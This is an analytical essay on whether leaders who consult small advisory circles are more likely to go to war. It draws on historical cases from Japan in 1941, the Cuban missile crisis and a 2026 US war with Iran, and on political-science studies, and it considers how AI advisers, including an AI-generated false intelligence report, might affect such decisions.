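In August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump had received explicit warnings. A few days before the war began, he sent for Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, and asked her whether he should attack Iran in full force. According to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), she replied that killing the supreme leader could bring to power a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran would probably try to close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces and allies. The administration had reportedly kept Gabbard out of the earlier Venezuela planning.

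Before the Iran war, senior officers warned of casualties and of the strain on weapons stockpiles. Vice President JD Vance argued for negotiating first, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026), and Trump dismissed the worries about munitions, saying the military could handle any problems. Even Secretary of State Marco Rubio and CIA Director John Ratcliffe reportedly ridiculed Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's prediction that the war could topple the Iranian government. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* collects these reports and calls the result "permission capture," in which a president hears sound intelligence but gives more weight to people who make action sound easy.

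The sources are mostly anonymous, and six months into a war that has gone badly, officials have an obvious reason to say they warned against it. But the White House had already confirmed the main point two weeks into the war, when Leavitt said on the record that advisers had briefed Trump on a possible closure of the strait and had told him that a hard-line successor was the most likely outcome. This is the best-supported part of the story because Leavitt and the leakers agree on it, though she wanted to show that he was well prepared and they wanted to show that he was reckless.

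The heads of agencies reached Trump, but the specialists below them had no regular meetings at which to work through the consequences. This is consistent with *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, which describes a president who followed his gut with a tight circle around him while frustrated intelligence officials remained outside. CNN's *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz* reports that senior Treasury and Energy officials did attend some planning sessions, yet the Pentagon and the National Security Council still badly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait.

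The cuts mainly removed the work that should follow a warning. Gabbard could tell Trump in a sentence that Iran might close the strait, but arranging tanker escorts, an agreed release of oil reserves and evacuation flights takes weeks of meetings among departments, which the council's staff exists to convene. Such meetings might also have made the consequences of the war harder to dismiss, but that is a guess. The writer John Dickerson doubts that process was the problem. He contrasts Iran with Vietnam and Iraq, where institutions failed along with the president, and thinks that in this case the intelligence was right and the president rejected the process.

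The advisory circle kept shrinking during the war. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lost about 200 people to firings and reassignments between 1 June and late July 2026, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Techdirt's *In The Middle Of A War* (2026). Gabbard had resigned by then, and her temporary replacement, a mortgage regulator, had no national security experience. Some objectors remained. Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) reported that Vance and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the joint chiefs, raised concerns about escalation at a White House meeting in July, around the time the United States appeared to pause its bombing.

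These accounts attribute the cuts to Loomer's demands for loyalty, Trump's dislike of bad news, the fear of leaks and what the CNN investigation called his "shoot-from-the-hip management style". Rubio called the cuts "right-sizing". None of the accounts attributes them to AI, and the main dismissals came in April and May 2025, more than six months before Trump reportedly questioned Grok about Venezuela.

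### Japan, 1941

Japan's leaders went to war with the United States after a series of formal consultations. Ministers and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs met regularly in liaison conferences. The most important decisions went to imperial conferences, held in Emperor Hirohito's presence on 2 July, 6 September, 5 November and 1 December 1941. Nobutaka Ike translated the surviving notes in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

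When Hideki Tojo became prime minister in October, the emperor's adviser told him to reconsider the question of war from the beginning. On 1 November the liaison conference met for more than sixteen hours to compare three courses: avoiding war and enduring the American oil embargo, deciding on war at once, or preparing for war while negotiating until a deadline. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, and the finance minister, Okinori Kaya, questioned the military's case. The navy's chief of staff admitted that he could not say how the war would go after two years. Togo and Kaya asked for the night to think, and agreed to the third course the next day.

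In August 1941, young officials and officers at the Total War Research Institute, a government school, simulated a war with the United States and correctly concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo, then war minister, heard their presentation and replied that real wars don't go according to desk exercises.

The leaders had the information and heard the doubts, and they chose war anyway. Each conference started from what the last one had decided, which made reversing course look like disloyalty, and the army and navy each hesitated to be the first to admit that it couldn't win. But the procedure didn't keep every leader fully informed. At the end of November Togo had to ask the navy for the date of the attack so that he could time his diplomacy, and the chief of staff lowered his voice to tell him.

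### What the narrow cases have in common

In all six narrow cases the leader excluded people mainly to protect a decision that was already taking shape, usually by keeping it secret. Eden hid a plot from his own diplomats, Saddam and Putin wanted surprise, Blair's government did not want to upset the UN talks, and Trump's team feared leaks. In Iran's case, the demand for loyalty had reduced the staff long before there was anything to keep secret.

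Leaders usually kept the advisers they needed for the opening attack and excluded those who understood what would follow. Fitzmaurice and Wood knew the law, Sherfield knew how Eisenhower would react, and Ogarkov knew how many men it takes to hold a country. Few of those excluded had secret information that would have changed the leader's mind. Eden, Brezhnev and Trump all heard the central objection and went ahead, and it was available to Putin in the press.

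An AI could have produced Ogarkov's objection or Khodarenok's forecast in seconds, but these leaders already had enough forecasts. By leaving people out, they avoided questions from an ambassador or a roomful of ministers who had read the papers, and the departments that would have to cope with the results lost weeks of preparation. Asking an AI would not have made the leaders face those questions or prepared the departments.

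AI caused none of the narrowing in these cases. Three of them date from before the public could use the web, and the Russian invasion came nine months before ChatGPT. Eden narrowed his circle by leaving his ambassador in the car, and Saddam did it by using a separate army. Secrecy, loyalty and fear have been enough on their own to shrink a leader's circle, so anyone who wants to show that AI does the same would have to separate its effect from theirs.

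## Whether small decision circles make war more likely

Political scientists have found little sign that the number of advisers a leader consults has much effect on its own on whether the leader goes to war. The advisers' views on force, and whether the leader gets information that somebody has checked, seem to matter more. These findings come from experiments and from studies of thousands of decisions, including peaceful ones, which researchers used to try to avoid two problems with case histories. Eden, Saddam Hussein and Putin each confided in a few people and then went to war, but histories like theirs include no peaceful decisions for comparison. A leader who has already decided on war also has good reasons to keep people out, so the decision may have shrunk the circle.

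### The crises that ended peacefully

Suppose a historian studies ten crises that ended in war and finds that the leader relied on a small circle in eight of them. That sounds damning, but it means nothing until the historian also looks at ten crises that ended peacefully. Here are three invented results for those ten:

| Peaceful crises with a small circle | Small-circle crises that ended in war | Large-circle crises that ended in war |
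|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 11 (73%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 17 (47%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

If small circles were as common in the peaceful crises as in the wars, they made no difference. If they were rare in the peaceful crises, they look dangerous, and if they were more common there, they look slightly safer. The percentages of crises ending in war are all too high, because this historian picked equal numbers of wars and peaceful crises, while most real crises end without war. That doesn't affect which column is higher.

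Some crises handled by small circles have ended peacefully. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy debated the Soviet missiles in Cuba in secret with a dozen or so advisers, and the crisis ended without a war.

Studies that look only at major uses of force miss the cases where consultation led a leader to drop the idea. A president might suggest a blockade, hear from the navy how many ships it would take, and abandon the plan the same afternoon. Leaving out these cases makes advisers look less useful than they are. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, call this "truncation bias". They avoid it by counting every substantive foreign policy decision that American presidents made in the meetings they studied, from changes in military spending to the blockade of Cuba.

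### Leaders who have already made up their minds

Comparing wars with crises that ended peacefully doesn't show whether small circles cause war, because leaders already set on war may consult fewer people to hide their plans. Suppose 100 leaders face a crisis, half of them set on war and half undecided, and that 60 per cent of the determined leaders and 10 per cent of the undecided ones go to war, however many people they consult. If 40 of the determined leaders narrow their circles but only 10 of the undecided ones do, war follows in 50 per cent of the cases with narrowed circles and 20 per cent of the others, even though circle size has no effect.

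In this example, 40 of the 50 leaders with small circles are determined and 10 are undecided, and 25 of the 50 go to war. Of the 50 leaders with large circles, 10 are determined and 40 are undecided, and 10 of the 50 go to war. Leaders with small circles go to war two and a half times as often, even though the size of the circle has no effect here.

Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Johnson's leaning toward war could explain both the exclusion and the escalation. Humphrey's absence could also have made it easier to keep escalating, and a single case can't separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers need to study leaders whose circles shrank for reasons unrelated to war, or run an experiment that randomly assigns people to decide alone or in groups.

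### The advisers' views on force

Jost and colleagues assembled records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their foreign policy advisers, from Harry Truman's administration in 1947 to Ronald Reagan's in 1988. Most of the meetings were informal, and some involved only the president and one adviser. The researchers split the records into 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people.

The researchers then estimated how hawkish each person was, meaning how readily that person saw force as useful and appropriate. They used Cold War surveys that had asked American foreign policy professionals fifteen questions about force and recorded their party, education, military service and other characteristics. They trained a model to predict the answers from the characteristics, then applied it to the biographies of the people in the meetings. This avoided the circularity of calling people hawks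 because they had recommended war.

In a sample of 258 meetings, about one in three of the presidents' contributions sought information or opinions, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some disagreement. Advisers gave the advice their backgrounds would suggest. In another sample, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than people at the 20th.

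The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were hostile, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. The researchers averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The expected number of hostile decisions per meeting was 0.14 at the most dovish average and 0.42, three times as many, at the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, although eight presidents are too few for a strong test.

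A president who already wants to be tough might invite hawkish advisers, so the researchers tried to rule this out in several ways. They compared meetings within the same administration, controlled for the topics on the agenda, and repeated the analysis using only the National Security Council members required to take part in every formal meeting. They also examined, without the meeting data, whether senior officials' views were related to how often the United States entered a militarised dispute each month. Advisers' views mattered in every test. Presidents also did not just hire people like themselves, since differences between administrations accounted for only 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness.

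The records cover one country during the Cold War, and 44 per cent of the decisions come from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency alone. Nobody assigned advisers to presidents at random, so some of the effect may still reflect what presidents wanted. The largest gap for the question of small circles is that every decision in the data came out of a meeting, so there is no comparison with orders a president gave after talking to nobody.

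The results do make it possible to work out roughly what happens when a circle loses members. Six of Eisenhower's officials in 1954 had these estimated scores, on a scale from 0 to 1: Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 0.72; Charles Wilson, defence secretary, 0.60; Allen Dulles, CIA director, 0.54; George Humphrey, treasury secretary, 0.54; Robert Anderson, deputy defence secretary, 0.45; and Vice President Richard Nixon, 0.42. If all of them spoke equally, the study's estimates imply the following:

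| Advisers in the room | Average hawkishness | Expected hostile decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.54 | baseline |
| Without Anderson and Nixon | 0.60 | about 18% more |
| Without Radford and Wilson | 0.48 | about 16% fewer |

Both smaller groups have four members, yet one raises the estimated risk of war and the other lowers it. The calculation is rough because it applies an average pattern across forty years to one set of officials, but it shows why group size predicts so little.

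Hawks may also have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. Robert Schub, who worked on the same data, argues that they win arguments because others, especially conservative leaders, defer to them, according to FIU's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*. He found no sign that experience or social connections gave advisers more influence. In a mixed group, doves may therefore need to outnumber hawks to have equal influence.

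In Elizabeth Saunders's theory, advisers matter because they can hurt a leader by leaking, obstructing or going public. Jost and colleagues add that advisers also matter through the advice they give, because presidents face many problems on which they have no settled view. An AI cannot hurt a leader in these ways, but it can give advice.

### Dictators and the colleagues who can remove them

Most governments keep no records that outsiders can read, so researchers who study dictatorships look at how power is shared instead. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether powerful insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. She then compared how often each type started militarised disputes in the second half of the twentieth century.

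Civilian regimes with powerful insiders, such as a ruling party's central committee, were no more belligerent than democracies. Personalist dictators, whom nobody could remove, started more conflicts. Military juntas did too, although a junta's leader answers to fellow officers.

Juntas are the most useful case here for judging small circles. If having to deal with colleagues were enough to restrain a leader, juntas should behave like party regimes. Weeks argues that they behave differently because officers are less sceptical of force than civilians are, which fits what Jost and colleagues found in Washington.

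Weeks's categories are based on who could punish the leader, not on whom the leader consulted, though the two probably go together, since a dictator can't easily ignore colleagues who can remove him. Leaders' own intent also complicates the comparison, because, as Weeks points out, personalist systems tend to bring to power people who are unusually willing to use violence. Saddam Hussein might have invaded Kuwait even if a central committee could have overruled him, though it would have been harder.

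### Whether information reaches the leader

Scholars have long disagreed about whether government departments make war more or less likely. *Decision by Design* (Jost, 2018) summarises one school's view that soldiers, diplomats and spies want different things, so the decisions they make together are inefficient and lead to more miscalculation and violence. On that view, a leader who leaves them out could make war less likely.

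In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost argues that whether small decision circles make war more likely depends on how the departments are connected. He calls a system *integrated* when defence, foreign and intelligence officials all take part in decisions and can see and challenge one another's information. In a *siloed* system, each department reports to the leader, but none can check what the others say. In a *fragmented* system, the leader decides without them.

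Pakistan's system was siloed in 1999, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved the operation that became the Kargil war with India. He had no good way to test the army's advice, and the diplomats who could have told him that other countries would not tolerate the move had no part in checking the plan. India's system was fragmented in 1962, when Jawaharlal Nehru listened to civilian advisers and sidelined defence officials who feared that India could not hold his new outposts on the Chinese border. India lost the war that followed.

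To test the argument more widely, Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared how their crises turned out. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, reports that states with integrated institutions achieved their aims more often than others. She considers the biggest contribution of the statistical analysis to be its finding that institutional design predicts decision-making in crises better than regime type does.

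Jost also looked at why leaders choose one system over another. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader or, in some countries, overthrow one. Leaders who fear this keep their officials apart or exclude them, and leaders who care mostly about domestic affairs tend to exclude them. This helps with the problem of intent, because such leaders narrowed their circles for reasons that had little to do with any particular war. But a leader's lack of interest in foreign affairs may lead both to neglect of the foreign ministry and to poor handling of crises, in which case the neglect would not be the cause of the poor handling.

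Comparing the same leader at different times avoids part of this problem. Mao Zedong allowed wide discussion during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1962. He then cut himself off from officials he distrusted, and in 1969 he badly misjudged a border crisis in which his forces ambushed Soviet troops. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) argues that the earlier arrangement should work better because it passes officials' information up to the leader and because competition between departments improves that information. But China also went through the worst of the Cultural Revolution between the two crises, so much more than the advisory system had changed.

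Jost's book measures whether a state got what it wanted from a crisis, not whether it avoided one. A better-informed leader might start just as many fights but choose them more carefully. A failed crisis doesn't prove a miscalculation either, since a leader may knowingly accept poor odds. Jost's evidence therefore supports the claim that cutting officials out leads to wars that go badly, but leaves open whether it leads to more wars.

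Mastro objects that he treats information as clearer than it usually is. Officials are often as uncertain as the leader, and different departments read the same report differently. Leaders also tend to dismiss accurate intelligence that conflicts with what they already believe, and no advisory system can force them to accept it. She also doubts that anyone knows how much information is enough when a decision has to be made quickly.

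Her review appeared in August 2025, after the first cuts to the National Security Council. She wrote that Trump seemed to be creating a fragmented system and that miscalculation might follow. The war with Iran began about six months later. The war supports her objection as much as Jost's theory, since the council's staff was too thin to work through the consequences, but Trump had also heard the main warnings and discounted them.

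Officials also carry messages to the other side, and Casler and Jost (2025) argue in *Lost in Transmission* that a state's own institutions can garble them. Their cases include India's talks with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965. A smaller circle could reduce this risk because fewer people would handle each message, but it could also increase it, since an ambassador whom the leader has told nothing may reassure an enemy the leader means to threaten.

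### How well the group argues

Two older studies tested whether good discussion leads to good results. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth published the first in 1987 in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. For 19 international crises since the Second World War, they checked accounts of the American government's deliberations for seven faults, including considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the preferred one, searching poorly for information, reading it selectively and failing to plan for things going wrong. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for the level of international conflict. The more faults the discussion had, the worse the outcome was on both counts.

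This is one of the few studies to measure conflict itself, but it covers only 19 cases, all American. Hindsight is a bigger worry. Historians who know that a policy failed tend to look for what went wrong in the meetings, and to forgive sloppy meetings when the policy succeeded. David Welch, a political scientist, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis in 1989 and argued that the deliberations had been much more flawed than the three researchers had judged. They replied that he had made major errors. Scholars disagreed this much about the most heavily documented crisis of the Cold War, so ratings of the less well-known ones deserve some caution.

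Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow extended the approach in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), with 39 cases from nine administrations. They too found that the quality of the process affected the success of the policy, and they traced that quality partly to how leaders had staffed and organised their governments before a crisis and partly to the leaders' personalities. The hindsight problem remains, and the role of personality suggests that a closed-minded leader may cause both poor discussion and poor decisions.

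None of the seven faults concerns the size of the group, so a president with three frank advisers could avoid all seven while a cabinet of twenty commits them.

### Groups against individuals

Experiments can deal with the problem of intent because researchers decide at random who works alone. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, reports three large experiments, each testing a different bias that makes people more ready for conflict. The biases were thinking less of a proposal because it comes from an adversary, assuming that the other side intended any harm it did, and taking risks to avoid a loss but playing safe with a gain.

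Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. It made no significant difference whether the members decided together or one of them had the final say. More diverse groups were as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), Wayne said the research challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea". Kertzer applied it to Ukraine, saying that the invasion had gone worse than Putin expected and that Putin might take greater risks to recover. Kertzer said group deliberation was unlikely to reduce that kind of risk-taking.

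The participants were not officials, had no specialist knowledge to share, and made decisions that had no consequences. The experiments therefore test whether discussion corrects a bias that everyone in the group has, and it seems not to. They don't test whether a logistics officer would have pointed out that the fuel would run out in four days, which is the sort of information Jost's integrated institutions are meant to bring to light.

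### Size and independence

There is a reason to expect larger groups to do better. LeVeck had argued with Neil Narang in *The Democratic Peace and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that governments in which more people take part should make fewer mistakes, because one person's error partly cancels another's. Statistics makes it possible to work out how much. Suppose each adviser estimates how long an enemy will hold out, and the leader averages the estimates. Compared with one adviser's typical error, the error of the average is

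√(r + (1 − r) / N)

where N is the number of advisers and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the advisers make unrelated mistakes. If r is 1, they all make the same one.

| Number of advisers | Errors unrelated (r = 0) | Errors half shared (r = 0.5) | Errors mostly shared (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% | 92% |
| 16 | 25% | 73% | 90% |

When advisers' errors are unrelated, going from four advisers to sixteen halves the error of their average estimate. When they share half their error, the extra twelve remove only about six percentage points of a single adviser's error, and two advisers with unrelated errors do better than all sixteen. Leaders don't literally average their advisers' estimates, and hardly anybody estimates only one number before a war, but the same logic explains a good deal of the evidence. The biases that Kertzer, Holmes,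 LeVeck and Wayne tested are common to nearly everyone, so adding people doesn't cancel them. An army chief and a foreign minister are wrong about different things, so hearing both helps.

Advisers who are afraid to speak, as Saddam Hussein's generals were, have the same effect as advisers who agree. Nobody has measured candour across many governments. Researchers mostly infer it from the rules or from records of discussions, so its separate effect is hard to judge.

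The closest thing to a direct figure on group size comes from the American meeting records. Jost and colleagues controlled for the number of attendees while testing something else, and found that larger meetings produced no fewer hostile decisions than smaller ones. Each additional attendee was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in hostile decisions minus cooperative ones. This is evidence against the idea that adding a few people to a meeting makes a government more peaceful, but it doesn't prove that larger groups are more warlike, because presidents probably call in more people when a threat is serious.

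The evidence is therefore strongest that advisers' views affect how many hostile decisions leaders make, and fairly good that information flow affects whether crises end in failure. The studies of discussion point the same way as Jost's but are older and weaker. Almost no evidence shows that a small circle by itself makes war more likely, and no good study covers leaders who consulted nobody.

### If AI is what shrinks the circle

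AI's effect on the risk of war will then depend mainly on which advisers it replaces. Leaders are most likely to drop people they value for factual knowledge, such as regional analysts and ambassadors, and will probably keep the military chiefs because they have to carry out the orders. In the American records, chairmen of the Joint Chiefs were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state, so a circle that lost its diplomats and kept its generals would on average lean further toward force. The opposite could happen if a leader used AI to check the claims of generals pressing for a strike and then stopped inviting those generals.

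An AI adviser also has its own biases. Jost and colleagues weighted each adviser's views by that person's share of the talking. If the same pattern held for machines, an AI that supplied half of a leader's advice would count for half of the group. Some models escalate readily in war games, and this tendency would matter more than if the AI were one adviser among ten. A single instruction to favor restraint could also have a large effect.

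AI could restore some of the information that leaders lose when their advisory circles shrink. A system that reads every department's reports can show a prime minister that the foreign ministry and the army disagree, which Nawaz Sharif could not easily find out. But a leader who consults such a system alone is in something close to a siloed arrangement, because the army never sees the system's answer and can't point out that it is wrong. The system may also have fewer reports to draw on. Jost argues that officials who can't influence a decision stop working hard to find out what the leader needs to know. An ambassador who learns that the prime minister consults the system may therefore make fewer calls.

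If every ministry relied on the same model, the leader would move toward the right-hand column of the table above without losing any advisers.

The problem of intent gives some reassurance. If small circles and wars have gone together mainly because leaders determined to go to war hid their plans, the pattern is weak evidence about a prime minister who stops phoning the foreign ministry because a chatbot is quicker. That leader is not planning a war and may never plan one. The danger is that in a later crisis the leader will be undecided, and will have lost the habit of consulting the people whose doubts might have changed the decision.

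Narrowing of that kind would also give researchers a new way to test whether small circles make war more likely. If a government gave its leader an AI system on a date unrelated to any crisis, researchers could compare consultation and decisions before and after, without having to guess what the leader had wanted all along. They would need records of the meetings and of the leader's conversations with the AI, but the American meeting records that Jost and colleagues used end in 1988.

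## Whether consulting people slows escalation

Consulting people often slows a leader down, and the fear that AI will make wars easier to start is based on that effect. But consultation can also slow a peace deal or hurry a leader into a war, which may be one reason researchers find that the size of a leader's advisory circle has so little effect.

### How friction stops an attack

Consulting people slows escalation partly because it takes time. A cabinet meeting or a round of comments from ministries delays an attack by hours or days, during which the enemy may back down or a better option may turn up. In August 2013, David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support joining American strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and lost the vote. Barack Obama then decided to ask Congress. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the strikes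 never took place.

If nothing changes during a delay, the attack is only postponed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in mid-January 2026 Trump's top security advisers expected him to order strikes on Iran within hours, and that the Pentagon had told staff at its base in Qatar to leave. He held back under pressure at home and from abroad, but went to war six weeks later. Waiting can also increase the pressure to attack if the other side is using the time to finish a missile site.

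Consultation can also change a leader's decision by giving them a new fact, such as how many people a strike would kill, but only if they are still open to changing course.

Legal review can stop an attack if the lawyer judges it unlawful and the people who must carry it out refuse to act without legal approval. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Admiral Boyce, Britain's chief of the defence staff, insisted on a clearer assurance that the war would be lawful than the attorney general's long opinion gave. He got a definite yes within about a week. The review delayed the government by a few days, and the armed forces could then go ahead with a clear conscience.

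Officials can also refuse or resign. In June 1999, after the Kosovo war, Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO did. Wesley Clark, the American general commanding NATO's forces, wanted the runway blocked. His British subordinate, General Mike Jackson, told Clark he would not start the third world war for him, and the plan was dropped after both men called their capitals. Resignation works best as a threat. Robin Cook left Blair's cabinet on 17 March 2003 after making a strong case against the Iraq war, and the invasion began three days later.

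Leaks can also slow escalation by depriving an attacker of surprise or rousing opponents at home, and the fear of a leak can have the same effect. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme four years earlier. George W. Bush published the main findings because he was sure they would leak, and he wrote in his memoir that they tied his hands on military action. But leaks don't always restrain a leader. Shortly before the 2026 war with Iran, news outlets reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had urged caution. Trump attacked the reports online, according to The Daily Beast's *Insider Spills Trump’s Secret Situation Room Meltdown*, and still ordered the war.

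### An illustrative sum

Suppose that each person a leader consults has a 10 per cent chance of raising a decisive objection, meaning one that makes the leader drop the plan. The figure is invented. Suppose also that the chances are independent, so that one person's silence tells you nothing about the next person's. Each person then has a 90 per cent chance of not stopping the plan, and the chance that at least one of N people stops it is

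1 − 0.9^N

If each person a leader consults has an independent 10 per cent chance of slowing an escalation, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent with ten people and 27 per cent with three. The first person adds 10 percentage points and the tenth adds just under 4, so a leader with ten advisers loses less by skipping one than a leader with three, who loses 8 points.

Real advisers often think alike or keep good objections to themselves, and both make a leader less likely to hear a good objection. Ten advisers in two camps, each with a single shared view, are no more likely to raise one than two independent advisers would be.

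| Who the leader consults | Chance of at least one decisive objection |
|---|---|
| Ten people who think independently and speak freely | 65% |
| Three people who think independently and speak freely | 27% |
| Ten people in two like-minded camps | 19% |
| Ten independent people who voice one objection in five | 18% |
| Ten people who all think alike | 10% |

Three candid advisers raise more objections than ten frightened ones if the frightened ones voice fewer than about a third of theirs. Advisers may also hold back for reasons other than fear. Caine warned Trump about the risks of a war with Iran but never told him directly that it was a terrible idea, according to a *New York Times* account that Newswav carried. Some officers think it isn't their place to say such a thing.

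The arithmetic also treats every decisive objection as a good one, though an adviser can be persuasive and wrong. The same arithmetic applies to peace offers. If a leader shows a ceasefire proposal to ten people, each with a 10 per cent chance of blocking it, the proposal has a 35 per cent chance of surviving. The other government has to agree too, so if both sides consult ten people, the chance falls to 12 per cent. If both consult three, it is 53 per cent.

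### The Chinese ship

Friction only just kept American forces from boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report in 2026. The report circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials went back to the underlying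 intelligence and called off the operation.

There was time for the correction, since it takes hours to get aircraft and a boarding team to a ship. But the number of people who saw the report hardly mattered, because they were all looking at the same document in the same familiar format, and commanders believed it. In the sum, ten such readers count for about as much as one. Only the people who looked at the information behind the report had an independent chance of objecting.

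One of CNN's sources thought that the episode had "almost started a war", which may be too strong, as a boarding would more probably have led to a serious diplomatic row. The sources' other warnings are harder to dismiss. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, they told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint standard for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

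Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive identifies the officials who found the mistake or reports that the question reached the White House. Had a president read the same false claim in a private chat and ordered the boarding, the officers would have received an order instead of a report. They would still have had the hours it takes to reach the ship, but no analyst to call or file to recheck.

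### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike and cancelled it the same evening. He tweeted the next day that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had answered 150, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due.

The sequence of his consultations was more complicated than that. His senior advisers discussed the options with him during the day, and most of them favoured a strike. He also met congressional leaders in the afternoon. According to a *Washington Post* report excerpted by Small Wars Journal, he had received the Pentagon's estimate of up to 150 casualties in a detailed briefing earlier that day. That evening, the *Post* reported, he called his top advisers to the Oval Office and went through the risks again, while his national security adviser, John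 Bolton, argued hard for going ahead.

*The New York Times* gave a different account of the evening, in which Trump reversed himself without consulting his vice president, secretary of state or national security adviser. Pentagon lawyers had drawn up the figure of 150 as a worst case, and White House lawyers passed it to him. According to The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, Bolton wrote in his memoir that Trump attributed the figure to someone he didn't name. According to a summary in Iran Times (2022), Mark Esper, who became acting defence secretary a few days later, wrote that Trump first chose the option likely to cause the most damage and casualties, then cancelled it hours later when he heard the number.

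Trump's own account of the canceled 2019 strike on Iran is the least likely. Ron Elving of NPR, quoted in MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike* (2019), doubted the timing, and presidents don't normally approve a strike before anyone has mentioned deaths. Trump told a similar story in May 2026, when he claimed to have been an hour away from ordering new strikes on Iran. According to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026), American officials said he hadn't made a decision.

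In every version, though, the people closest to the decision didn't stop the strike. If Trump had consulted only Bolton and the others who wanted to hit back, he would probably have gone ahead. A casualty estimate seems to have led him to call it off. It may have come from lawyers, whose job includes asking whether the harm is out of proportion to the provocation. Trump explained to an interviewer, "I didn't think it was proportionate" (Fortune, 2019).

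Trump was also receptive to advice against war. Fortune described him as long opposed to getting drawn into a conflict in the Middle East, and the *Times* reported that the Fox News host Tucker Carlson had been telling him that a war with Iran would cost him re-election. Carlson held no post, so talking to him bypassed the official advisers, much as talking to a chatbot would now. In this case, bypassing them led away from war.

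Bolton wanted the strike. He defended its cancellation in public but was angry enough to consider resigning, a step people tend to associate with officials trying to prevent a war.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that days of argument can move a government away from an attack, and that a secret deal among a few people can end a crisis. When John F. Kennedy saw photographs of the Soviet missile sites on 16 October, he and most of his advisers leaned toward bombing them. Five days later he had settled on a naval blockade.

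Many of the participants in Kennedy's talks on the Cuban missile crisis changed their minds as they heard new information or considered new perspectives, the historian David Coleman writes in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. The military could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy every missile before the Soviets fired some. The CIA was not sure it had found them all, and by late October American intelligence had spotted only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles on the island. A surprise attack also reminded people uncomfortably of Pearl Harbor. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, worried that the bombs would kill Soviet technicians and force Moscow to respond in kind, with "no sure way of limiting conflict", according to notes described by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

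None of these objections was obscure, and a good AI could list them all in a minute. But the same people had known most of the facts on the first day and still leaned the other way. They seem to have needed the time to absorb those facts.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, advisers also objected to the more restrained option, a blockade. On 19 October, when one participant recalled that the group had tentatively agreed on a blockade the night before, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, quickly replied that he had not concurred, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The chiefs unanimously wanted a surprise attack on the missile sites, as Time recounts. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* shows that the head of the navy, Admiral George Anderson, argued the next day that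 the blockade was the dangerous option because it would bring a confrontation with the Soviet Union instead of Cuba.

It is hard to say how much credit the debate deserves for Kennedy's choice of a blockade. According to History News Network, he met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October to tell them his decision, not to consult them. He already preferred a blockade by then, and he may have been moving that way on his own. But he had at first favoured bombing, so something had changed his mind.

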